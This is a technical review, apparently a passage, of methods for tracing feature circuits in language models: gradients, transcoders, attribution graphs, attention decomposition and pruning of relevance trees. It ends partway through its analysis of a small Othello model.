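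A feature's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. P contributes 2 on the first board, but removing P would lower $f$'s activation only from 1 to 0, because it can't go below 0. Such differences can accumulate when several non-linear steps separate a feature from its target.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Researchers often want to know how a feature affects something much further downstream, such as the next-token logits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) define this effect as the change in some measure $m$ of the output when they replace the feature's activation $a$ on an input with another value $a'$ and let the later layers recompute. The new value can be zero or the feature's activation on a second input that differs in one relevant way.

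This takes a separate run for every feature. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects together by assuming that $m$ changes in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Scoring every feature takes two forward passes and one backward pass. With $a' = 0$, the score is the negative of activation times gradient, because it estimates the change in $m$ when the feature's activation is set to zero. If $m$ is $f$'s pre-activation and $u$ reaches it by addition alone, the gradient is $R(f,u)$ and the estimate is exact.

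The straight-line assumption can fail when a feature has a threshold. Suppose $m$ is $f$'s activation instead of its pre-activation. On the first board, the estimated change from removing P is −2, but the true change is −1. On the second board, $f$ is well below its threshold, so a slight change in O has no effect and O's gradient is zero. Yet removing O completely would activate $f$.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over $N$ points between the two values:

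$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\frac{k}{N}a + \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)a'} .$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points. In the example, ten points are enough to get close to the true changes:

| Feature set to zero | True change in $f$'s activation | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
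| P, first board | −1 | −2 | −0.8 |
| O, second board | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The remaining errors come from thresholds that fall between two sample points. Using more points would reduce these errors, but each point needs its own gradient. Features that feed into one another also need separate calculations, so the extra computation grows with both $N$ and the number of successive steps in the model. The intermediate points may also be combinations of activations that no real input produces, and then their gradients add noise.

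Marks and colleagues checked both estimates against the true effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, which are followed by the most computation. Integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there.

### Linearising an MLP in an Othello model

Another way to handle an MLP is to replace it with a linear function that gives the same output on one input. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this for a six-layer Othello model with 1.2 million parameters. They trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on the output of every attention layer and MLP, then traced logits and features back to earlier features.

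Their linearisation uses the fact that common activation functions multiply a neuron's input by a gate. ReLU's gate is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest, while GELU's gate changes smoothly. They compute the gates $g$ from the MLP's full input, hold them constant, and pass each upstream feature through the MLP separately:

$$\text{ADC}(f,u) = f_e \cdot \bigl[(a_u\,u_d W_{\text{in}}) \odot g\bigr] W_{\text{out}} .$$

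Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's two matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. ADC (approximate direct contribution) equals activation times gradient for ReLU but not for GELU, where the gradient also includes changes in the gate.

To test whether ADC finds the right features, He et al. compared it with removing each upstream feature from the MLP's input and rerunning the MLP. They used each method to list the top five contributors to each of 180 MLP features. The average overlap between the two lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 0.68, about the score of two lists that share four of their five features.

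ADC misses a feature that helps $f$ by turning off a neuron that would have suppressed it. The neuron's gate is then zero, so no credit passes through it. In one case, ADC traced a feature in the fifth MLP mainly to the constant offsets of two SAEs. He and colleagues suspect a neuron that implements "a or b" as

$$c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

If either input is 1, the ReLU term is zero and the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. Removing one feature at a time doesn't help when both inputs are 1, because the remaining input keeps the output at 1.

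The circuits they found show how the model updates its board, on which "mine" and "theirs" swap after every move. A feature in the third attention layer, which represents the contents of six squares, drew its three largest contributions from three successive moves. One head supplied information from the current player's moves, and another from the opponent's. But these three contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning, so a tree that kept only the top three could describe the evidence correctly but greatly understate how much of it there was.

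A second circuit concerns a disc that has just been flipped. The three largest contributors to the relevant MLP feature represented three consecutive moves along one line, and He and colleagues conclude that the MLP combines them with a logical "and". The rules make this plausible, but the ranking doesn't prove it, because whether all three are required depends on the bias. He and colleagues present both circuits as selected cases on particular inputs and don't claim to understand the model in general.

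### Linear graphs with transcoders

The gates of an MLP linearised this way change with the input, so its connections may change too. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) avoids this by replacing the MLPs of GPT-2 Small with transcoders. For a given attention pattern, each direct connection is then an activation times a fixed weight. If a feature's main contributor is active again on a new input, the feature will probably be active too, unless something new inhibits it.

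Ge and colleagues score a node $v$ by $a_v \cdot \partial a_t / \partial a_v$, its activation times the gradient of the target $t$. Along a path through several features, the score still depends on which of those features are active, because each has a threshold. But for the set of features active on the input, the scores of the graph's starting nodes (embeddings, positions and SAE errors) add up to the target's activation. After removing some nodes, Ge and colleagues can therefore calculate, without running the model again, how much of the activation the remaining nodes explain.

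Their clearest result concerns a feature in the second attention layer that is active inside square brackets. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for "[" in the first MLP supplied 104.1% of the in-bracket feature's activation at a "1", 102.6% at the "2" and 314.2% at the "3". These shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. At the "3", most of the inhibition came from a feature for "]", which had just appeared. The weights alone could have shown that the "[" feature is evidence for being inside brackets and the "]" feature is evidence against it, but not how closely the evidence was balanced at each token.

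On average, 83.8% of the "[" feature's contribution passed through one attention head. Ge and colleagues also traced the circuit for a harder task, predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". This circuit closely matched the one earlier researchers found by studying whole attention heads.

### Scoring features by their effect on the output

Marks and colleagues looked for the features behind a task instead of the causes of a single feature. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form to the other. A feature scored highly if replacing its activation with the one from the other input would change that preference. They averaged each feature's scores over many pairs to get its score for the task.

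For most edges between an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$, the score is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_d}\,\frac{\partial a_d}{\partial a_u}\,(a_u' - a_u).$$

An edge that skips an intermediate component needs a correction, because the gradient from $u$ to $d$ also includes the route through that component. The factor $\partial m/\partial a_d$ makes this score different from $u$'s contribution to $d$'s activation. Even if $u$ supplies all of that activation, the edge scores zero when $d$ has no effect on the verb. Explaining why $d$ was active would require using $d$'s own activation as the measure.

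Marks and colleagues tested the circuits by setting everything outside them to its average value. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance on new sentences, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half. They acknowledge that this comparison unfairly favours the features, because some nodes in the feature circuits are SAE errors, which are whole vectors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

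The circuit interpreted in detail was for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected the subject's number and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundary of the relative clause and helped carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit was small enough to read, with 86 nodes, but it preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

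The scores were still useful for changing a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They inspected the highest-scoring features and removed those related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0% without retraining.

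### How attribution graphs compute their edges

Ameisen and colleagues returned to single prompts and applied the linear approach to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graph covers all the active features on a prompt. The edge from $u$ to $f$ is

$$A_{u \to f} = a_u \sum_{\ell}\, u_d^{(\ell)} J_{\ell} \cdot f_e ,$$

where $u_d^{(\ell)}$ is what $u$ writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries that vector forward to the place where $f$ reads the stream. It sums the direct route through the residual stream and every route through attention heads, but no route through another MLP. Effects that pass through other features appear as chains of edges.

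The transcoders and the fixed attention patterns and normalisation factors make this path linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a program does the calculation. It marks the patterns and factors as constants, so that gradients don't pass through them, and then runs one backward pass from a target node. That pass gives the weights of all the edges into the target, and repeating it for every node completes the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same calculation for Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text.

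In the acronym example, the graph has three main paths to the output "DAG", one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Along each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. These activate features that promote "DAG".

The length of such a path depends partly on the transcoder. On one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. When the prompt ended in "Copenhagen", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read, but it omits the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another in the per-layer graph. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter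 explanation is wrong about how the model works.

Some of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, where tracing has to stop. Ameisen and colleagues call the share of influence that can be traced back to the token embeddings the replacement score. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Their completeness score also gives partial credit when a node's immediate inputs are features, even if errors lie further back. For the same graphs, it was 0.80 and 0.78. The per-layer graph therefore explained each step almost as well, but much less of the influence could be traced all the way back to the embeddings.

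*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, its method beat a per-layer TopK transcoder by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness. A JumpReLU transcoder came second on the replacement score despite the worst reconstruction error. It had 452 active features per token, which created more paths for influence through the features, so comparing these scores is misleading unless the transcoders have similar numbers of active features.

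### Why attention went where it did

Freezing the attention pattern makes the edges easy to calculate but leaves the pattern itself unexplained. Suppose P has an activation of 4 on an earlier move, a head places half of its attention there, and the fixed weight through the head is 0.5. P's contribution is then $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 1$. The graph includes this contribution but doesn't explain why the head placed half of its attention on that move. If it had placed only a twentieth there, the contribution would have been 0.1.

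*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the name to copy, which is nearly all there is to explain in this example.

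An attention pattern starts as a set of scores, one for each pair of positions. The score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is a product of two residual streams, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$S_{ts} \approx \sum_{u,v} a_u(t)\,a_v(s)\;u_d\,W_Q W_K^{\top} v_d^{\top} .$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Feature $u$ is at the query position, and feature $v$ is at the key position it attends to. Bias and error terms account for the difference.

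The 2024 studies had already used this decomposition. He et al. examined an attention head in an Othello model that attends to the opponent's moves, and found that its highest-scoring feature pairs represented the colours of the two moves. Ge et al. studied a feature that predicts "M" after the second "Web" in a sentence containing "WebM" twice. One feature for the earlier "M" supplied 35.0% of its activation, and seven related features together supplied another 33.0%. The relevant attention head attended to the earlier "M" largely because a "Web" feature on the query side matched a feature for "the previous token was Web" on the key side.

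Kamath and colleagues connected these explanations to the graph by calculating how much of each edge passes through each head. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connected only adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. The share that head $h$ carries from $u$ to $f$ is

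$$a_u\,a_f\,A^h_{ts}\,\bigl(f_d \cdot u_d W_V^h W_O^h\bigr).$$

This uses $f$'s decoder vector, like the forum post's score for attention features. They reason that an SAE's encoder only infers activations and isn't part of the model's computation. A transcoder's encoder, however, is part of the replacement model. This makes the forum post's choice more defensible than it first appears, although He and colleagues use the encoder for the same kind of connection.

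For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

A more surprising case came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when the question said red instead. In both cases, features at the word "banana" fed into the answer, and the main difference was which heads carried the information. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did when the colour was wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads flipped the answer to "No". An edge that sums over all heads would have hidden this mechanism.

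The attention a position receives depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own, so a full explanation also has to cover the positions that received less attention. Kamath and colleagues find the effects of those positions only by manual inspection. They also use SAEs instead of transcoders, which gives up linear paths through the MLPs, so their MLP edges may hold only for the prompt in question.

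An attention feature may also be spread across several heads, leaving no single head to credit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse features that could draw on any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active to reach the same reconstruction error. They report this as preliminary evidence that attention features are spread across heads. They also tried adding SAE features for attention outputs to attribution graphs, as the forum post does, and found it only moderately useful. The new nodes were often easy to guess from the existing graph, and they didn't explain the attention patterns.

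Other researchers replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which breaks attention into many sparsely active units, and combined it with transcoders to trace a copying circuit in a two-layer model. The model was too small to reveal much else. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that by April 2026 a public tool could build such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, the tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to the attention score.

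These lists can reveal what a head is matching. An article in Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a head that attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". A feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line is involved, whereas an ordinary copying head would match identical tokens. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and find that attention scores are high when features align within them.

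Researchers can also retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2's attention sparse. Covering 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the original model. However, the simpler circuit belongs to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

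### What the weights show about other inputs

Contributions show which evidence was present on an input but miss evidence that mattered because it was absent. On the first Othello board, A1 is legal partly because it is empty. O is inactive there and contributes zero, so a tree built from that board's contributions would include P but not O, and would not show that the square had to be empty. Weight relevance keeps O in the tree, with a score of −0.5.

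Comparing two inputs can recover O. If the replacement value comes from the second board, attribution patching gives O an effect of $(8 - 0) \times (-0.5) = -4$ on $f$'s pre-activation. But choosing the second board is easy only if one already suspects that occupancy matters, and no ordinary board would reveal N's connection to $f$.

How well a feature's contribution on one input generalises to others depends on the path it takes. If one transcoder feature affects another only through addition, its contribution has the same sign on every input, because feature activations are never negative. If the path runs through an MLP's own neurons, even the sign can change between inputs, so a feature that matters on every input may have an average contribution close to zero.

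## Growing and pruning the relevance tree

A relevance tree leaves out almost every upstream feature, so its contents depend on the rule for keeping branches as well as on the score.

### The algorithm

In pseudocode, the forum post's procedure is:

```
grow(f):
    if f is an embedding:
        return f with no branches
    U = all nodes permitted upstream of f
    compute R(f, u) for every u in U
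    if f is an attention node:
        keep the two nodes with the highest R
    otherwise:
        keep the node with the highest R and the node with the lowest R
    return f with grow(u) as a branch for each node kept
```

The model's wiring determines which nodes are permitted. Each of the small Othello model's three layers has, in order, a LayerNorm, an attention layer, a second LayerNorm and an MLP. Together with the embeddings and the logits, these make 14 groups of nodes. As before, an attention or MLP node takes input only from the LayerNorm group just before it, while a LayerNorm node can take input from any earlier group that isn't a LayerNorm. The post's rule doesn't cover the logits, but the post's tree connects the A1 logit directly to a feature of the last MLP, so logits apparently follow the same rule as LayerNorm nodes.

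The post considers only "alive" features, those active on at least some inputs. It splits each attention feature into one node per head, which it says probably weakens the scores of features that several heads compute together. For closer views of a single node, it shows two features of each sign instead of one.

Dunefsky and colleagues use much the same procedure for transcoder features in language models, but they measure importance by contributions on one input instead of by weight relevance. They keep the most important features at each step, which produces a set of paths back from the target. They then merge the paths into a graph in which every node, edge and path has its own attribution.

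### Negative evidence at attention nodes

The post keeps only positive features at attention nodes, on the grounds that attention doesn't pass on negative ones. This is partly right, since attention weights and feature activations are never negative and so can't reverse a contribution's sign. But the remaining factor, $f_e \cdot u_d W_V$, is negative whenever $W_V$ maps $u$'s decoder vector to a vector pointing away from $f_e$, and this makes the contribution negative.

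Keeping only positive features can lose part of the explanation, as with the in-bracket feature in GPT-2 Small. Ge and colleagues found that the inhibition from "]" passes through the same attention head as most of the positive contribution from "[". A tree with only positive features at that node would show the opening bracket but omit the closing one.

The rule makes more sense for the post's own attention score, which is used to find the pieces that make up $f$'s decoder vector. Pieces with positive scores are natural to keep, but they don't show what would stop $f$ from being active.

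Inhibition can also come from competition for attention, which no score for a single upstream feature can measure. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so attention to one position leaves less for the others. The head in the bracket example attends to both "[" and "]" whatever the current token is, so a closing bracket may also weaken the feature by drawing attention away from the opening one.

### How large the tree gets

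A path from a logit to an embedding can pass through all 14 groups, which takes 13 steps. With two branches per node, the tree has at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ paths from root to leaf and $2^{14} - 1 = 16{,}383$ nodes. Most trees will be smaller because a LayerNorm node can have upstream nodes in a much earlier group. A branch that goes from the last layer's second LayerNorm straight to the previous layer's MLP skips two groups and can contain only a quarter as many paths. Keeping two features of each sign at every node would raise the limit to $4^{13}$, about 67 million paths. The post's closer views avoid this by stopping after one step.

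Many nodes in a large tree repeat features that appear elsewhere in it. In the example from the earlier sections, P and Q both represent lines that A1 would flank, so a feature for "A1 is empty" might be upstream of both. A graph would contain this feature once, with edges to both P and Q, while a tree repeats it under each, along with everything further upstream. If only two features mattered in each of the 13 earlier groups, a graph would need 27 nodes, but the tree could have 8,192 paths.

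The copies are useful because each branch is a complete chain of evidence, and the signs along it show which way the evidence points. A feature that activates O ("A1 is occupied") is evidence against A1 being legal, and a feature that suppresses O is evidence for it. The same feature may be evidence for legality on one path and against it on another, and the tree shows these roles separately. However, it's easy to mistake the copies for independent evidence, and the tree doesn't show a feature's total effect. Merging the paths, as Dunefsky and colleagues do, solves both problems.

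### What a fixed number of branches loses

In the example, the weight relevances are 0.5 for P, Q and N, and −0.5 for O. A tree that keeps one feature of each sign includes O and only one of the three tied features, so it omits at least one of P and Q, even though either can activate $f$ when the bias is −0.5. In the 1,000 positions used to calculate ERA, $f$ was active together with P in 100 and with Q in 70. If $f$ was active in 150 positions, a tree that kept only P would miss what activated $f$ in the 50 where P was inactive. If the tree kept N instead, it would contain no real evidence for $f$.

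The post's restriction to alive features would exclude N, which is never active, but would still allow a feature that is active on other boards and never together with $f$. That feature's score would be just as misleading.

Using ERA, which multiplies the weight relevance by co-activation statistics, changes what survives:

| Rule | Features kept |
|---|---|
| One of each sign, by $R$ | O and one of P, Q and N |
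| Up to two of each sign, by $R$ | O and two of P, Q and N |
| One of each sign, by ERA | P and O |
| Up to two of each sign, by ERA | P, Q and O |
| Two largest by ERA, ignoring sign | P and Q |

O's ERA is only −0.002, but the signed rules keep O because no other feature competes for the place reserved for negative evidence. Reserving this place partly makes up for ERA's poor handling of inhibition. In a real model, though, many other slightly negative features would compete for it, and O might not be kept.

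Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, tested the effect of strictly limiting the number of features kept in two language models with cross-layer transcoders. One task was to predict a name, such as "Mary" after "John gave the bag to". For each prompt, they ranked the active features with a gradient-based score and kept the top $K$, counting a feature separately at each token position. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained, on a scale where 0 matches a corrupted baseline and 1 matches the full model.

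| Features kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Even 200 features preserved only about half of the preference. Some of the shortfall may come from transcoder errors, since the comparison is with the original model. But the share preserved rose steadily as the number of features increased from 50 to 200, which shows that the features below the cut-off mattered.

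One possible reason is that some features matter only in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani define the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ as

$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}),$$

where $M$ is the improvement from restoring the features in brackets. If the bias in the Othello example is −1.5, restoring P or Q alone leaves $f$ inactive, but restoring both gives it an activation of 0.5. Their synergy is therefore 0.5.

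They re-ranked the features near the cut-off by their typical synergy with eight features sampled from those safely above it. With 50 features, the preserved share rose from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma. With 200, it didn't change. The gains are small compared with the standard deviation across prompts, which was about 0.17 in Llama and 0.4 in Gemma. Pairwise synergy seems to explain only a little of the loss, and most of it probably comes from leaving out so many weaker features.

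### Pruning by influence

Choosing branches one node at a time can also miss the most important feature in the graph. Suppose a target gets 40% of its input from one feature and 30% from each of two others. The 40% feature gets its input equally from G and H, while J supplies all the input to the other two. J accounts for 60% of the target's input, and G and H for 20% each. A tree that keeps only the top feature at each node follows the 40% feature and never reaches J.

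Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating each node's influence through the whole graph before removing anything. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the sum over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

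A node's influence is the sum of its entries in $B$ for the output tokens, each weighted by that token's probability. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph manageable. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

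Because influence uses absolute values, an inhibitory feature such as O can survive pruning by the same criterion as P. The drawback is that opposing paths don't cancel, so a feature that raises the target along one path and lowers it equally along another still has influence, even though its net effect is zero.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses the same formula with a single feature as the target instead of the model's output. Its graphs typically have about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges before pruning, and only a small fraction of the edges carry much influence.

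For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues avoid building the full graph. They start from the output, estimate which unexplored nodes have the most influence, trace back from the top few, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. This is similar to growing a relevance tree, except that all the unexplored nodes are ranked together at each step, so a node with many important inputs can have many branches and an unimportant node may have none.

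Comparing scores across a whole graph works only if the scores are on a similar scale. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes edges either with one threshold for the whole graph or by keeping a fixed share of the total relevance between each pair of layers. If the scores between two layers are a hundred times smaller than elsewhere, a single threshold could remove every edge between them, while a fixed share would keep the largest. Either rule can leave fragments that no longer connect to the prediction, so a final step removes everything that isn't on a path to it. A relevance tree can't leave such fragments because it grows outward from its target.

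### Pruning during the backward pass

Standard attribution scores every node by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the target, then removes the nodes that score below a threshold $\tau$. Suppose feature $v$ adds 1 to the target, and $v$'s activation of 1 is the sum of 3 from $u$ and −2 from $w$. The scores are 1 for $v$, 3 for $u$ and −2 for $w$. With $\tau = 2$, standard attribution removes $v$ but keeps $u$, even though $u$ affects the target only through $v$.

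Ge and colleagues propose hierarchical attribution, which prunes during the backward pass. It reaches $v$ first, removes it and stops the gradient there, so $u$'s score falls to zero and $u$ is pruned too. They compared the two methods on 20 examples of the "Mary" task at 30 thresholds. For a given number of remaining nodes, hierarchical attribution consistently preserved more of the logit.

The algorithm requires $\tau$ to be positive, so it removes every feature with a negative score. With $\tau = 0.5$, the example keeps $u$ and $v$ but loses $w$. The remaining graph appears to explain an activation of 3, or 300% of the true value, because the inhibition is missing. Applying the threshold to the absolute score would be a simple way to keep evidence against the target.

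### Training for few connections

Another option is to train the transcoders so that each feature has few connections. A second forum post reports preliminary results from doing this with a learned mask, which has a 0 or 1 for every pair of upstream and downstream features. A 0 removes the connection on all inputs, and a penalty during training favours zeros. A connection between features that are never active together doesn't help reconstruction, so the penalty should remove it. Drawing the graph then requires no cut-off, because each pair of features is connected either on all inputs or on none.

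The experiments used Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections increased, but it remained high, and many features stopped activating during training. In the version the author examined closely, the median feature had about 100 upstream connections. That is too many to read, so the displays show only the few strongest, which brings back the top-$k$ rule. The connections often looked reasonable, but the author doubts they reveal much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs would, and did not compare the two. The author expects obvious gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

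Feature splitting is one obstacle. If the upstream dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats instead of one for animals, a downstream feature that responds to any animal needs a connection to each. The masks also don't explain attention, because the attention patterns come from the original model.

This approach also requires deciding how much to keep, since the weight of the penalty determines the number of connections, much as $k$ or $\tau$ does elsewhere. Its advantage is that reconstruction error measures what is lost by keeping fewer connections. The first forum post doesn't measure what is lost under its two-branch rule.

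### Reading a branch

A finished tree is a diagram of numbered features, and the reader still has to work out what each one represents. The Othello post does this by averaging the boards on which a feature is active, giving more weight to boards where its activation is higher. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if a statement such as "A2 is theirs" is true on board $x$, and 0 otherwise. The displayed value is

$$\bar{s}_f = \frac{\sum_x a_f(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_x a_f(x)} .$$

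If $f$ activates at 3 on a board where A2 is theirs and at 1 on a board where it isn't, the value is 0.75.

These averages are easiest to interpret when a feature responds to one fixed pattern. They are less helpful for a feature that responds to a line in either the column or the row. If half its boards have only the column line and half have only the row line, each line gets a value of 0.5. The values would be the same if half the boards had both lines and half had neither. A value may also be high just because the property is common. If A1 is empty in 90% of all positions, we learn nothing about the feature from a value of 0.9 for "A1 is empty".

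Co-activation tables can show how the branches combine. The Othello post takes this idea from Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They define necessity as how often the upstream feature is active when the downstream one is, and sufficiency as how often the downstream feature is active when the upstream one is. Suppose again that $f$ is active in 150 of the 1,000 Othello positions, and that P is active in 110, Q in 80 and O in 400. Combined with the earlier co-activation counts, this gives:

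| Upstream feature | Active together with $f$ | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Q | 70 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| O | 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

P and Q look like alternatives, because $f$ is usually active when either one is, but is often active without one of them. If $f$ needed both, the necessity of each would be close to 1. An unrelated feature could also have values as low as O's, so O's values should be compared with a baseline. The baseline is 15%, the share of all positions where $f$ is active, and $f$ is active in only 1% of the positions where O is active.

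Balcells and colleagues applied these measures to SAE features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens, counting a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its maximum activation. They looked for pairs of upstream features with a necessity or sufficiency of at least 0.999. A feature for Estonia seemed to require both a feature for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A feature for the word "currently" seemed to require only either of two features for current events or states.

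These readings could be wrong. The two features upstream of "currently" have nearly the same label and may be duplicates. A feature can also have a necessity of 1 without being a cause, just because it is active whenever the downstream feature is. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer, and Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on so few cases could be spurious.

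The Othello post also shows the cosine similarities between features, which help to identify duplicates. If both positive branches have nearly the same vector, the tree probably shows the same evidence twice and may have left out different evidence. Duplicates can also fill successive levels. Balcells and colleagues found almost identical "panic" features in six consecutive layers, which would take up six levels of a tree. Their SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which carries information forward from earlier layers. The Othello post's attention SAEs and MLP transcoders should have fewer such copies, because each reproduces the output of a single component. Its LayerNorm transcoders could still have them, because they reproduce the whole stream in normalised form.

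Ameisen and colleagues combine related features into "supernodes". In their acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. They tried clustering features by decoder vectors or graph connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed, so they group features by hand.

A feature's neighbours can also show that its label is wrong. GPT-3.5 labelled one feature as "words related to padding or cushioning" and a feature in the next layer as relating to objects with flat surfaces. The activations of the two had a correlation of 0.99, so Balcells and colleagues checked the tokens and found that the first feature was responding to the words "pad" and "pads".

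## What the trees showed for one move in a small Othello model

The forum post works through one prediction, the move A1, in a model small enough for one person to train a dictionary for every component. The author, who was new to interpretability and working alone, called the post a preliminary report. The same person probably wrote the 2025 blog post with the F2 neuron. Both posts shrink the board to 6×6 because the computation needed to run such a model grows with roughly the sixth power of the board's width.

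The model has three layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 600,000 parameters, roughly a fortieth of the original OthelloGPT's 25 million. Its top prediction is a legal move 99.3% of the time, so about one prediction in 140 is illegal, compared with one in 10,000 for the original. The model's way of checking legality must therefore be somewhat unreliable.

The author trained 12 dictionaries: three SAEs for the attention layers, three transcoders for the MLPs and six for the LayerNorms. Each recovered at least 94% of the loss. This usually means that replacing a component's output with the dictionary's version raises the loss at most 6% as much as deleting the component would. But a path from the A1 logit to a token can pass through all 12 dictionaries, and their errors may add up.

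### The strongest path

Starting at the A1 logit, the author followed the edge with the largest weight relevance at every step, ignoring its sign, and interpreted each feature from its average board. The table lists the main features on this path and their neighbours. (The post's labels count layers from zero.)

| Feature | Label in the post | Location | Boards on which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
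| Inhibitory feature | m2f683 | Third layer, MLP | A1 legal, except when the model is predicting the final move |
| Union feature | LN2l2f256 | Third layer, second LayerNorm | A1 legal |
| Column feature | m1f145 | Second layer, MLP | A1 empty, A2 theirs, A3 mine |
| Row feature | m1f154 | Second layer, MLP | A1 empty, B1 theirs, C1 mine |
| Occupancy feature | m1f759 | Second layer, MLP | A1 occupied |
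| Occupancy feature | a0f416h6 | First layer, attention head 6 | A1 occupied |

From input to output, the path starts at the tokens, and the column pattern has formed by the second layer's MLP. The path then runs through the union feature and the inhibitory feature to the A1 logit. It makes sense to find the column pattern there, because that pattern makes A1 a legal move.

Along the strongest path, however, evidence that A1 is legal oddly makes A1 a less likely prediction, because the inhibitory feature at the last step lowers the A1 logit. This path therefore can't explain why the model predicts A1. The explanation must lie in branches that raise the logit, and the post doesn't trace any of those in the same detail.

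### How the union feature combines its evidence

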